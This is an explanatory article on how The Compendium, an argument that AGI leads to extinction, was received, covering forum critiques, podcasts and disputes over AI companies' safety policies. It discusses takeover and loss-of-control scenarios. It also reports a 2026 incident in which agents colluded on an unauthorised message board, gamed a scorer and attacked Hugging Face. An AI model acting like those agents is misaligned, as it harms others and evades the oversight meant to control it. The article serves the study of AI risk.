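# The reception of The Compendium on AGI extinction risk: criticisms and the authors' replies

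## What The Compendium says and where it was discussed

The Compendium is a long online document about the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi published it in October 2024 for non-technical readers with no prior knowledge of AI. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any task a person can do on a computer, and the companies competing to build it. The authors conclude that this race could kill everyone and that humanity has to stop it. Criticism came mainly from internet forums whose members already discuss AI risk, and the authors answered some of it there.

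### The authors and their organisations

Leahy and Alfour founded the company Conjecture with Sid Black in 2022. In its launch announcement, Conjecture described itself as a London startup that aimed to "scale alignment research", which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and principles that their makers or users intend. Its venture investors included Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried. Most of the founders and early staff had worked in EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that Leahy co-founded in 2020 to build large language models and release them openly. Leahy had therefore helped to build the kind of system he now warns about. Shimi, previously an independent researcher, was also among Conjecture's early staff.

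Conjecture's main research programme was "cognitive emulation". The explainer *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* says that the most powerful current AI systems reason in opaque and possibly alien ways, and that Conjecture wanted to replace them with systems of bounded ability whose reasoning people can follow and control. A chess system built this way would play well for the same reasons a good human player does. Leahy ran the company until 2026. That March, he announced that the project was ending and that he was moving to ControlAI as its US director.

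ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns in Britain and the United States. Miotti is its founder and chief executive, and its *About Us* page lists Shimi as a policy researcher. The staff draft bills, seek press coverage, make videos and lobby politicians. ControlAI now calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence that would bind both companies and states. It reports that it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and congressional staff since mid-2025.

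Three of the five authors hold or have held posts at an organisation whose central demand follows from the document's conclusion. Readers should not treat The Compendium as a neutral survey of expert opinion for that reason, though it is no reason to reject the argument. The authors do not present it as one. They call it a "comprehensive worldview" and say it collects the arguments behind their own view of the AGI race.

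### The argument in brief

*The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, opens by stating flatly that humanity risks extinction from the AIs it creates, and adds that no one knows how to keep control of AIs that outsmart us. The fuller summary they posted with it depends on a three-level scale.

AGI is the lowest of them, and The Compendium defines it in two ways that do not quite match. At the start of the summary, it is artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence. Further down, AI "will functionally be AGI" once it can do all the tasks a human can do on a computer. The argument depends on the later definition, because AI research is computer work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. *The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that also warns of extinction, defines it more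 fully as AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. "Godlike AI" is The Compendium's own term for the top of the scale, AI so powerful that humanity could not resist it.

With those terms in place, the reasoning of Leahy and colleagues runs as follows.

1. **Resources limit AI progress, and insight does not.** Companies improve their models by brute force, which means more chips, more data and more money. No missing scientific idea stands in the way. Since nobody has a formal theory of intelligence, the authors dismiss most debate about whether AGI is possible as "pseudoscience" and go by observation: AI abilities are rising fast and passing human scores on one test after another.
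2. **AI that can do all computer work can do AI research.** Automation takes over one task after another until none of this work is left. At that point the machines can carry out the same research that produced them.
3. **Superintelligence follows quickly, and then godlike AI.** Each improvement speeds up the next. In the body of the document the authors think it possible for an AI about as smart as all of humanity to move past every human scientific frontier within weeks or months.
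4. **Nobody can control such a system.** Living safely beside it would take breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel prize, billions or trillions of dollars, and progress in fields that have so far resisted scientific understanding. The authors suspect that too little time remains for this.
5. **The AI reshapes the world and is indifferent to what happens to us.** Malice plays no part. The comparison is with the Holocene extinction, the current wave of species loss, which people have caused mostly as a side effect of pursuing other things.

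The steps are different kinds of claims and need to be judged differently. Step 1 is a reading of a trend, so events can confirm or refute it. Step 2 is close to true by definition if the reader accepts the "all computer work" meaning of AGI. Step 3 is a forecast about speed, and much of the urgency comes from it, because slow progress would leave time to notice and fix mistakes. Step 4 combines a judgement about the current state of a science with a guess about the time left. The summary offers little support for step 5 beyond the analogy with humans and other species.

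The Compendium argues for the whole sequence, and its conclusion also depends on each step leading to the next. Someone can accept that AI will automate AI research and still expect people to keep control, or expect people to lose control and still doubt that extinction will result. Most readers who object dispute one of these inferences, so it helps to consider each separately.

The Compendium adds two political claims to this argument. The first is that present efforts will not prevent the outcome, because technical safety research is not on track to solve the problem and the people working on AI governance (laws, standards and international agreements) are ill-equipped to stop the race. The second is that many of these efforts have been "co-opted by the very actors racing to ...", who undermine regulation, cut corners on safety and increasingly stoke conflict between nations to justify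 going faster. The Compendium attributes this behavior to a belief that AI will give extreme power to whoever builds it first. One chapter sorts the people behind the race into five groups by motive.

Neither political claim follows from the five steps. A person could find the extinction argument convincing but think the charge of co-option unfair to the researchers concerned, or could share the authors' distrust of AI companies but doubt that AGI is near. The practical conclusion depends on both the extinction argument and the political claims. Leahy and colleagues end the summary by asking readers to oppose the race and the ideology behind it, and to build a global governance mature enough to develop technology "conscientiously and justly". They admit that humanity is far from this goal but believe it can get there.

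### Why the authors wrote it

Leahy explained the motives behind *The Compendium* about three weeks after its publication, in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024). He told the host, Gus Docker, that the idea was his and that he "roped everyone else in", though he thought he had probably not done the most work.

He gave three reasons. The existing arguments about AI risk were scattered across blog posts and interviews, and he wanted the whole case in one place. Much of that writing was also by specialists for specialists, so newcomers had to get through jargon. They also had to accept philosophical assumptions that the case does not need. He wanted The Compendium to avoid both.

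Leahy's remaining reason was political. He thinks that many people who speak about AI risk have conflicts of interest, or other motives for keeping quiet about certain disputes, and that some organisations deserved criticism which nobody had made clearly in public. He hoped that making it would "drive a wedge" between people who mistake one another for allies, and he considered himself free to do so because "my money doesn't really depend on anyone". That somewhat overstates his independence, since his company, Conjecture, had outside investors, including Karpathy, who had been a founding member of OpenAI. But Conjecture did not depend on grants from the donors he criticises.

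These reasons place conflicting demands on the document, because an introduction for the general public has to be short and free of insider disputes, while a critique of named companies and research programmes has to be detailed enough to stand up to people who know them well. Much of the later criticism concerns places where The Compendium attempts both.

The authors called The Compendium a "living document" that they would update as they learned more and changed their minds. They asked readers who agreed to point out where the arguments could be stronger, and readers who disagreed to say where the argument lost them and which points were the most significant "cruxes", meaning the points on which a change of mind would change the conclusion.

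### Where people discussed it

Most of the responses came on LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk has long been a main subject. The authors announced the document there under the title *The Compendium, A full argument about extinction risk from AGI*, and a podcast feed of LessWrong posts included a narration of the announcement. The thread has more than forty comments. About fifteen of them start a new discussion, ranging from a note about a misprint to a chapter-by-chapter critique. Two of the longest exchanges are among the commenters themselves. One is about whether military coups are a good model for an AI takeover, and the other is about whether an opening that mentions evolution will put off religious Americans.

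The authors replied in about seven places, mostly about errors of fact, the tone of the prologue and the practical advice. One reply addressed the complaint that the case for extinction lacked detail. One author wrote that there was "more to say later" in response to other comments in the thread. The authors did not reply there to the chapter-by-chapter critique, whose writer had asked for reactions, or to the longest attack on the extinction argument. Any answer to several of the most serious objections therefore has to come from the document or the authors' interviews.

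Part of the same thread appears on the Alignment Forum, a linked site for alignment researchers, but reading only that part would give a lopsided idea of the reception. It has five opening comments and four replies by the authors. Three of the five comments correct figures or facts in the chapter on the state of AI, one mostly lists wording changes, and only one addresses the extinction argument. The disputes about AI companies and about methods for supervising AI appear only on LessWrong.

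The announcement drew much less response on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The post by Leahy and colleagues there has a score of 9 and one comment, which asks about an odd unit in a footnote on training costs. Many people read both sites and may have seen no need to comment twice, so the weak response shouldn't be read as agreement or contempt.

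The Compendium set off a modest discussion by the standards of its field. *The Problem*, the introduction to extinction risk that Bensinger and colleagues posted on LessWrong in August 2025, has a score of 339 and 221 comments, roughly five times as many as The Compendium drew. The comparison is loose, since Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known writer on the subject, co-wrote *The Problem*, and a book by him on the same theme was due the next month.

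Two long interviews also covered The Compendium. The Future of Life Institute episode came out on 22 November 2024, runs for more than an hour and three quarters, and shows about 5,100 plays on one podcast hosting site. Leahy was the only guest. The institute was a friendly venue for him. In March 2023 it had organised an open letter, which he signed, asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Docker still raised some real objections, for instance that AI companies differ from tobacco or oil companies because they have ideological motives besides money.

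Leahy and Alfour appeared together on 30 March 2025 in Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Compendium* (2025), an episode of a podcast about AI research. The programme announced a "critical discussion". Its topics include how human intelligence differs from that of animals, how to regulate a risk that is hard to measure, the limits of current methods for keeping AI systems within bounds, and what democratic institutions could do. (The episode notes date The Compendium to 2023, a year too early.)

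This evidence is a small set of comments and conversations, and it is more useful for some purposes than for others. The forum critics knew the subject. Several checked figures against their sources, looked up quotations in context, or compared The Compendium's account of a research method with the method itself, and the validity of such checks doesn't depend on who makes them. The thread is also a fair place to look for gaps in the reasoning, since many of the commenters take extinction risk seriously and did not want the case to fail.

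The thread is poor evidence about the people the authors wrote for, because hardly anyone in it is new to the subject. Commenters who discuss ordinary readers rely on guesses or on what friends and relatives have told them. One of the authors reported that, in the feedback they had received, very technical readers complained about missing detail much more often than non-technical readers did. This is the closest thing to direct evidence about the intended audience, but it comes without numbers, and lay readers may not notice real gaps in an argument.

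The number of people who raised a point also tells us little about how many hold it. The authors had asked for objections, so a thread full of them is to be expected. They had asked people who agreed and wanted to collaborate to contact them, which kept some of the support off the forum. They had also put up an editable version of the text, where readers could leave corrections without posting on the forum. It is therefore better to consider whether each objection is right.

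The objections raise three separate questions. The first is whether the extinction argument is sound, from the automation of computer work to the death of humanity. The second is whether the authors describe other people fairly, especially the AI companies and the safety researchers they accuse of having been co-opted. The third is whether the document is factually accurate and whether its tone and advice suit the general readers it was written for.

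## Checking the argument that AGI would cause extinction

The most common objection to the extinction argument is that a central part of it is missing. The authors had promised "a full argument", but at least four commenters on LessWrong said they could not find one. The first, who had read the opening section and skimmed the rest, found nothing on why godlike AI would lead to extinction except a comparison with a smarter species. This commenter thought a sceptic could read the whole document, call it a nice story and reasonably remain unconvinced. They also doubted that anyone has a detailed and convincing argument for extinction, and only wanted the summary to warn readers not to expect one. Another commenter, who went through the document chapter by chapter, called the extinction part "badly argued" and asked whether it was mainly there to convey an intuition.

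### The missing step

One reader found a gap in the argument. The Compendium ends its chapter on catastrophe by asking why a godlike AI would not follow our goals or care about us, and says the next chapter, on AI safety, will explain. That chapter defines alignment and explains why it is hard, but not why a failure of alignment would leave an AI indifferent to people, when it might only leave the AI slightly wrong about what they want. The commenter pointed out that present chatbots know a good deal about human values and mostly act on them, so readers need a reason to think that small differences in values would do much more harm as AI becomes more powerful. The Compendium does explain that an indifferent AI does more damage the more powerful it is, much as people do to ants when they build, but this explanation assumes that the AI would be indifferent.

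The criticism is correct. The Compendium states that advanced systems "will pursue goals that will diverge from our own", which is the claim that needs support. The closest it comes to giving a reason is a passage about human disagreement. The passage says that cultures and religions differ over immigration or the role of the state, and that science has made little progress in reconciling them. It warns that unless we reconcile them, AI systems will control what happens next and protect only "a shadow of what we actually care about". But such an AI would hold a distorted version of human values rather than be indifferent to them, and the result could be a bad future in which people are still alive.

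The chapter-by-chapter critic also doubted that humanity has to settle its disagreements first, arguing that an AI could follow a constitution with procedures for resolving conflicts and making amendments. This is a fair answer to the question of whose values an AI should have, but it doesn't help if developers can't reliably give the system any chosen values.

In reply to the first commenter, one of the authors said they were working on this part, which technical readers in particular had found too thin, but offered no further argument. Leahy gave more of an argument in the Future of Life Institute interview, when Docker asked whether the main obstacle was giving advanced models good enough feedback. Leahy thinks the approach fails before that point, because feedback teaches a system which behaviour earns a reward, and deception can earn it too, as when a dog that has already had breakfast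 begs for another from whoever gets up next.

He also said that a chatbot can be useful even if it sometimes misbehaves, and that he uses such chatbots himself, but that the same error rate would be intolerable in a system with power over armies or governments. Leahy compared training out visible faults one at a time to trying to reach the moon by building taller and taller ladders.

This supplies much of what the commenters asked for. If training rewards the appearance of good behaviour, developers can't easily tell a system that shares their goals from one that has learned to look as if it does. A small defect also matters more in a powerful system, because the system acts in more situations and fewer people can correct it. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* rests on a similar premise, that companies will probably build superhuman agents whose goals nobody can reliably specify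 or verify. The objection would have been much weaker if The Compendium had included a page making this argument.

The argument would still not have shown that AGI would cause extinction. Leahy likens superintelligence to a sentient US government, far smarter than anyone alive, whose faults hurt people even though no official wants to hurt them. Real governments have many such faults, but they rarely kill everyone they govern. At one point he asks listeners to imagine that the whole government is out to get them, which turns an example of indifference into one of hostility. He expects events to be so confusing that hardly anyone understands them until, one day, people stop existing. That is a reason to think warnings might fail, but it doesn't explain what would kill everyone.

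### Humans and other species

In their summary, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues base their claim that AGI would be indifferent to humans on the Holocene extinction. One LessWrong commenter replied that the same history suggests a superintelligence would look after us. The commenter argued that people have started to value animals as they have become more intelligent, and cited zoos, nature reserves and attempts to bring back the mammoth.

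The reversed version is weak too. Reserves mostly protect what survived earlier destruction, and people set them up because they happen to care about animals. An AI would need some comparable concern for us, and the analogy was supposed to establish whether it would have any. Another problem with the original version is that nothing in it corresponds to training, since no other animal designed human beings, chose what they learned or tested them before releasing them. The Holocene extinction shows that a more capable species can destroy others without meaning to, but not how likely AI is to do the same.

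Leahy and Alfour had another chance to defend the comparison on Machine Learning Street Talk, in an episode whose contents list includes about eight minutes of debate on human and animal intelligence. The episode notes describe their fear as "intelligence domination", in which an advanced AI could subordinate humanity as humans dominate less intelligent species. Subordination is less severe than extinction, and it fits the evidence from animals better, since huge numbers of cattle and dogs live under human control. The commenter who identified the missing step similarly expected a godlike AI with roughly human values to restrict us the way we restrict animals in a zoo.

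Most people would regard the disempowerment of humanity as a catastrophe, and arguing that it will happen takes fewer assumptions than arguing for extinction. The commenter who reversed the analogy said that nobody can prove a superintelligence will kill us, and recommended that the authors try to show instead that it will disempower us and may have reasons to kill us.

### The chess comparison

The Compendium also uses chess to convey how hopeless a contest with superior intelligence would be. It says an average player, rated 1200 on the Elo scale, has a one in a million chance of beating a grandmaster rated 2500 and essentially no chance of beating the best chess program, rated 3600.

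Nobody in the thread checked these figures, but the Elo formula makes a check easy. It gives a player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, as

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Against the grandmaster d is 1,300, and the expected score comes to about 1 in 1,780. The Compendium's figure is too small by a factor of more than 500. One in a million is what the formula gives for a gap of 2,400 points, which is exactly the gap between the average player and the 3600-rated program, so the authors may have attached the number to the wrong opponent.

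Even the corrected figures are rough. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, who puts their own rating at about 1100, used Elo ratings to calculate odds of 1 in 24,000 against Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated player. But titotal called such estimates somewhat crude for very large differences in skill, and thought the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk. The error therefore doesn't affect the point that a much stronger player nearly always wins, though it does count against a document whose numbers newcomers are expected to trust.

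A more serious objection came from the commenter Meme Machine, who argued that the world, unlike chess, is not perfectly predictable. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, a tiny measurement error can change the whole outcome, so even an extremely powerful AI could foresee only so much. When titotal's essay appeared on LessWrong as *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, readers argued over the same question. One held that, because of uncertainty, an intelligence advantage makes a difference only on average and over a long time. Another thought real life is so far beyond human ability that a small advantage would probably be decisive.

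Chaos undermines the near certainty that the chess odds suggest, because the weaker side sometimes gets lucky in an unpredictable world, but the stronger side still has an advantage. Pilots cannot predict every gust of wind, but they can correct for each one as it comes. A system that notices and reacts faster than people do could likewise correct for events it did not predict.

The comparison with chess is also unrealistic because both sides start with equal forces, whereas humanity would start with nearly all the money, weapons and factories. Games in which a chess program gives up a piece are a closer match. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that a version of the Leela program, playing without a rook, which is a heavy handicap, won 39 fast games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Most of these games gave each side three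 minutes plus two seconds a move. In slow games, with 90 minutes a side, the program performed almost 600 rating points worse. Skill can therefore make up for a large material disadvantage, but much less easily when the opponent has time to think. This makes the speed of events important to The Compendium's argument, and critics have also challenged its forecast of progress within weeks or months.

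The chess analogy also assumes that the two sides want opposite things. The odds indicate who would win a conflict between people and a superintelligence, but not whether one would arise.

### Armies, coups and copies

According to The Compendium, both analogies reflect a general principle that powerful entities control weaker ones, and that the weaker can fight back only to the extent that the stronger "isn't all that powerful after all". Meme Machine answered with the example of armies. The US military could overthrow the civilian government but does not, and although coups happen, most countries do not face constant attempts. This is so even though governments have worse tools for controlling generals than developers have for controlling AI models, because nobody can read or edit a general's mind. A dump truck is also far stronger than the driver who steers it, and Meme Machine saw no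 reason why a powerful AI would lack similar controls.

Another commenter replied that an army is not a single agent. A coup requires coordination, and if American generals ordered one, their subordinates would report them. The commenter concluded that the principle stands, and that if you think you have found an exception, "your eyes are probably betraying you". But this defense makes the principle empty, because if every case of the weak controlling the strong only proves that the strong weren't really strong, no observation can count against it. We then can't use it to predict whether people will keep control of a particular AI.

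"Godlike AI" has the same defect, because The Compendium defines it as AI that humanity could not resist. Loss of control follows from the definition, but whether anyone will build such an AI remains open. The chapter-by-chapter critic agreed that literal godlike AI would probably cause a catastrophe unless people first solved a very hard form of alignment. The critic was more optimistic about the lower levels, AGI and superintelligence, and hoped humanity would agree to stop there.

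Essays outside the thread also disagree about the principle. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* defends it by arguing that, historically, smarter and better organised newcomers have typically rebuilt their surroundings to suit themselves. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to describe other ways powerful agents can end up coexisting. In those alternatives all the parties are powerful, so they offer hope only while people have real power of their own.

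The Machine Learning Street Talk episode has a counterpart to Meme Machine's cockpit. Its contents list names three levels of AI safety: alignment, corrigibility and boundedness. A corrigible system lets the people in charge correct it or shut it down, and a bounded one can act only within set limits. A badly aligned system that people could still switch off or confine would not necessarily kill anyone. The extinction argument therefore requires all three protections to fail, while the missing-step objection concerns only alignment.

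The coup example led to a longer dispute when another commenter asked why AIs would find coordination any easier than soldiers do. The commenter argued that people who worry about takeover treat a billion copies of a future model as one agent, although in practice the copies would have to organise, escape detection and hold on to power afterwards. The commenter still expected AIs to end up with most of the world's wealth and power, but lawfully, by acquiring rights and working within existing institutions. In this scenario, people might enhance their own minds to keep up, or stay relevant through law, custom and trade.

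The replies took on each part of this:

- **Copies.** A developer can copy a model millions of times and give every copy the same adjustments, so the copies share values to a degree that human groups never do. Another reply called the billion copies a distraction, because the main fear is a single system that improves itself until it can take over alone.
- **Trade.** In standard economics even a less productive party gains from trade, since the stronger party's labour is limited. That protection disappears if building another AI worker costs less than paying a person. AI owners would then want only people's land and other resources, as English landowners did when they enclosed the commons.
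- **Law.** History is full of people who broke rules when they thought they could get away with it. To assume that AIs would obey the law even when breaking it served them better is to assume that developers have almost completely solved alignment.

The point about law is the most convincing of the three. The point about trade shows that markets would not guarantee people an income, but taking their property would still require the law to fail or change. The commenter who made the point about trade also accepted that people might keep what they own if AIs' values favoured it, which brings the question back to alignment. The lawful scenario challenges the idea of a sudden and violent seizure of power, and with it the assumption that loss of control must end in death. But it is only a partial objection to The Compendium, because its defender conceded that human influence would decline, possibly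 until people were as dependent on AIs as stray cats are on us.

### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

The thread debated coordination among copies as a hypothetical, but it happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outsiders study the episode, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at the safety group Redwood Research.

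OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and some 700 went on to join the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

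This is strong evidence that AI agents can coordinate on a large scale without permission. More than 50 had joined the board within a few hours of the first message. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on it during the attack soon took part, although the agents recognised that the activity was unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), most of the activity came from copies of one unreleased model, which fits the argument that copies can easily act together. The episode is also evidence against relying on trained respect for rules when agents would gain by breaking them.

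It is much weaker evidence for a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They sometimes duplicated one another's work or fell into conflict, so they still had the coordination problems that the sceptical commenter described. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, as a reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. The agents also did not have to hold power against a government determined to take it back, which is the hardest part of a coup. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller inquiries into such incidents, including whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances and whether particular training runs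 produced the behaviour.

### Whether AI systems are goal maximisers

The incident is also relevant to Meme Machine's remaining objection, that The Compendium relies on an outdated picture of AI. In that picture, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, engineers give a machine a slightly wrong goal and the machine pursues it with superhuman skill until disaster follows. Meme Machine argued that modern systems understand the nuances of instructions, behave in a much more human way, and have no objective that they pursue doggedly. Without a reason to think that their goals are wrong from the start, the argument sounds as if a superintelligence would abandon its instructions "for no reason at all".

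Meme Machine is right that a premise is missing here. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a clever AI need not have good goals, but this doesn't show how often clever AIs will have bad ones. Leahy's point about feedback could supply that premise, because it explains how ordinary training might produce a system with the wrong goals.

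Human-like behaviour is not much comfort in any case. The commenter who identified the missing step argued that chatbots only act as though they share our values. They first learn to imitate every kind of character in their training text, and are then trained not to play the bad ones. A malicious prompt, or a situation that resembles a story about rogue AI, could lead them to play those characters anyway.

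The OpenAI agents do not fit either side's picture well. Many kept working for days on ways to get a passing score for tasks they believed impossible. But unlike Bostrom's single-minded machine, they also wrote of their excitement at finding one another and made sacrifices for the group. An AI evidently doesn't have to be that kind of machine to pursue a narrow goal stubbornly, so the danger The Compendium describes does not depend on the older theory being correct.

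## Checking its account of AI companies and safety researchers

The Compendium makes political claims about who is building AGI, why they are building it, and whether the people who promise to make it safe are helping. LessWrong commenters disputed several of these claims in detail, and events since 2024 are relevant to some of them.

### The five groups

Leahy went through The Compendium's five groups in the Future of Life Institute interview.

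| Group | What they want, according to Leahy | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Utopists | To build AGI themselves and use it to bring about a utopia | Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei; many people at OpenAI, including its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever; effective altruists |
| Big Tech | Power, whether or not they believe in the utopia | Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which back OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic |
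| Accelerationists | New technology of every kind, as a moral good | No names; he calls them basically libertarians |
| Zealots | AI replacing humanity | Google co-founder Larry Page; the AI scientists Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber |
| Opportunists | Money and power wherever they can find them | People who worked on blockchain before this |

Leahy warned that the groups overlap considerably and that the split is only a useful approximation. The AI race began with utopists running small companies, and Big Tech then took over most of the funding. He considers Big Tech more dangerous than the utopists because it is more practical and cares more about power.

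He also argued that money alone cannot explain the race. He said a hard-nosed Wall Street analyst could not have made sense of it before the recent boom. This is plausible for the early years, since DeepMind's founders set out to build general-purpose AI in 2010, long before anyone had a product to sell. It is less clearly true now that Big Tech funds the race. Big Tech's funding also fits badly with The Compendium's claim that the barrier to entry is low and falling. One LessWrong critic pointed out that matching a given level of ability is getting cheaper, but working at the frontier takes ever more resources.

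Commenters in the LessWrong thread otherwise hardly discussed the typology. They disputed particular accusations against companies, so the lack of objections to the typology is only weak evidence that it is right. Motives are hard to check from outside, and a company such as Anthropic could belong in two or three groups at once.

A rival account gives ideology an even larger role. In *TESCREAL*, Torres summarises a 2024 paper written with Timnit Gebru, which argues that the race grew out of a single movement. The movement's name, TESCREAL, is an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism, and Torres finds roots of it in twentieth-century eugenics. Globaia, in a simplified guide to the paper, adds that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to these ideas. Gebru and Torres trace the origins of people's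 aims, whereas The Compendium sorts people by their present aims. Their account is also less comfortable for Leahy and his co-authors, because much of the writing on extinction risk comes from the same circles.

The Buddhism and AI Initiative drew on both The Compendium and Gebru and Torres in its *Timeline of the AGI Movement*. It finds that they agree on the history but disagree about AGI itself. Gebru and Torres tend to treat AGI as a fantasy that serves capitalist ends, while The Compendium treats it as a real and near danger. A reader can therefore accept the account of the ideology without believing that AGI threatens human extinction.

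### The wedge

Leahy's aim to "drive a wedge" came from what he had seen in Washington. He said people from effective altruism or AI safety groups tell policymakers that AI could kill everyone, but say no when asked whether to ban it. He thinks the same movement contains one faction that wants to stop AGI and another that thinks building it is acceptable if the right company is in charge. When the two try to work together without recognizing this difference, he said, the result is confusion and betrayal. Leahy puts himself firmly in the first faction. He says no private company should build AGI in the foreseeable future, and that humanity should decide democratically whether to ever build it.

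Comments in the thread show that the split is real. One commenter thought oversight, control and careful scaling had "a decent chance of maintaining reasonable alignment". Another hoped AI development would stop before godlike AI, but not necessarily before AGI. Both engaged seriously with the danger but disagreed with the authors about what to do.

But Leahy and colleagues also make the stronger charge that the companies racing to AGI have co-opted many safety efforts. Disagreement about a ban doesn't establish that. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic says it works on powerful models because some safety methods work only on large models and the worst problems may appear only near human level. It admits that research done for this reason could speed up dangerous technology. Anthropic's argument may be wrong, but someone could believe it without having been co-opted.

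Leahy discounts such arguments because of who makes them. He says he would learn nothing from an oil company's chief executive telling him climate change was no great problem, because nobody who thought otherwise would have the job. This is a good reason to distrust an insider's confidence, but the insider's argument still needs an answer. Campaigners against AGI are also a group selected for their views.

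Leahy's most specific example of evasion concerns Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence threatened humanity's survival. Leahy says a senator later quoted the line at a hearing and assumed it was about jobs, and Altman agreed. If Leahy's paraphrase is fair, this suggests Altman was not candid, but it is not evidence about safety researchers.

In October 2026 the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio took a position close to Leahy's in an essay titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Bengio's standing makes that position look less eccentric, but his support doesn't prove co-option. Leahy's own reasoning also suggests a drawback to leaving, since he said that when people who care about the risk drop out of the race, whoever cares least takes their place.

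### How independent Leahy is

In 2023, the year before Leahy claimed to be financially independent, two anonymous writers questioned Conjecture's independence in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. They described themselves as a technical safety researcher and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They wrote that venture capitalists owned about a third of Conjecture, the founders controlled most of the votes, and the company had no clear plan for balancing profit against safety. They expected investors to push the company to develop products and then, if the products struggled, to build larger models.

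They also held Leahy partly responsible for the race, because EleutherAI, the collective he co-founded, had supplied much of the first team at Stability AI, which releases powerful models openly. But they judged that Conjecture had contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Conjecture called the post "a hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. It said the criticism relied on outdated private discussions with grantmakers. The post's writers denied this, saying that more than 90% of it came from public information and their own impressions. Conjecture conceded that its research output had been weak. It also argued, as Leahy did in the interview, that the leading companies were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors demanded it. Conjecture did not address its own investors' share or who would restrain the founders.

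A commenter who had talked to current and former staff defended the investors, saying they understood the company's mission. The anonymous writers said their sources reported a more product-focused pitch, but they could not name those sources, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

According to the post, Conjecture had also tried to raise money from funders close to effective altruism, and turned more to venture capital when that largely failed, so Leahy was criticising people who had turned his company down. His criticism may still be right, but The Compendium makes much of other people's conflicts of interest and should disclose this one.

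### The Anthropic quotation

The Compendium accuses Anthropic of contradicting itself. It quotes the company as writing "We generally don't publish this kind of work", because it feared that publishing would speed up AI progress, and points out that Anthropic then released Claude and advertised it as advancing the state of the art.

The chapter-by-chapter critic looked up the passage in *Core views on AI safety*. The sentence appears in a description of capabilities research, which makes AI better at tasks in general. "This kind of work" refers to that research, and publishing it would mean telling competitors how it was done, which is different from selling access to a finished model. Anthropic then explains that it trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

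The critic is right that the quotation shows no contradiction, but the authors missed a better argument a few lines further down. Anthropic also wrote that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)", and it justified releasing Claude by saying that the model was no longer so far ahead. That justification does not cover later models that advanced the frontier. The authors could fairly have asked what became of the earlier restraint, although a promise to be thoughtful is so vague that it is hard to break.

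The same critic doubted a similar charge, that OpenAI's stance on the European Union's AI Act was inconsistent with its support for regulation. The critic noted that judging this would require reading the Act, and admitted not having done so.

### Responsible scaling policies

The authors call the companies' approach to governance "reactive". They argue that most industries have to put safeguards in place before anyone comes to harm, and that AI companies have reversed the burden of proof. The critic answered that a responsible scaling policy plans for harm in advance. It sets levels of dangerous capability before any model reaches them, along with tests for each level and the safeguards that must then be ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first version, from September 2023, also committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate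 safeguards in place before the next level.

The critic is correct on this narrow point, and the authors never said whether they disagreed. The Compendium's complaint about the burden of proof is stronger. Under such a policy, a company keeps building until its own tests show that it needs more precautions, whereas a drug company has to show that a product is safe before selling it.

They also objected that no government enforces these policies and that companies can rewrite them at will. The critic replied that, without a law, a reasonable company should revise its policy as it learns, and credited Anthropic for announcing its changes.

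Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). The company explained that the safeguards it had planned for the most capable models might be impossible without collective action. Its new safety roadmap sets public goals that the company says are not "hard commitments". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if competitors did not match them, but concedes that outsiders could easily have thought it was binding itself.

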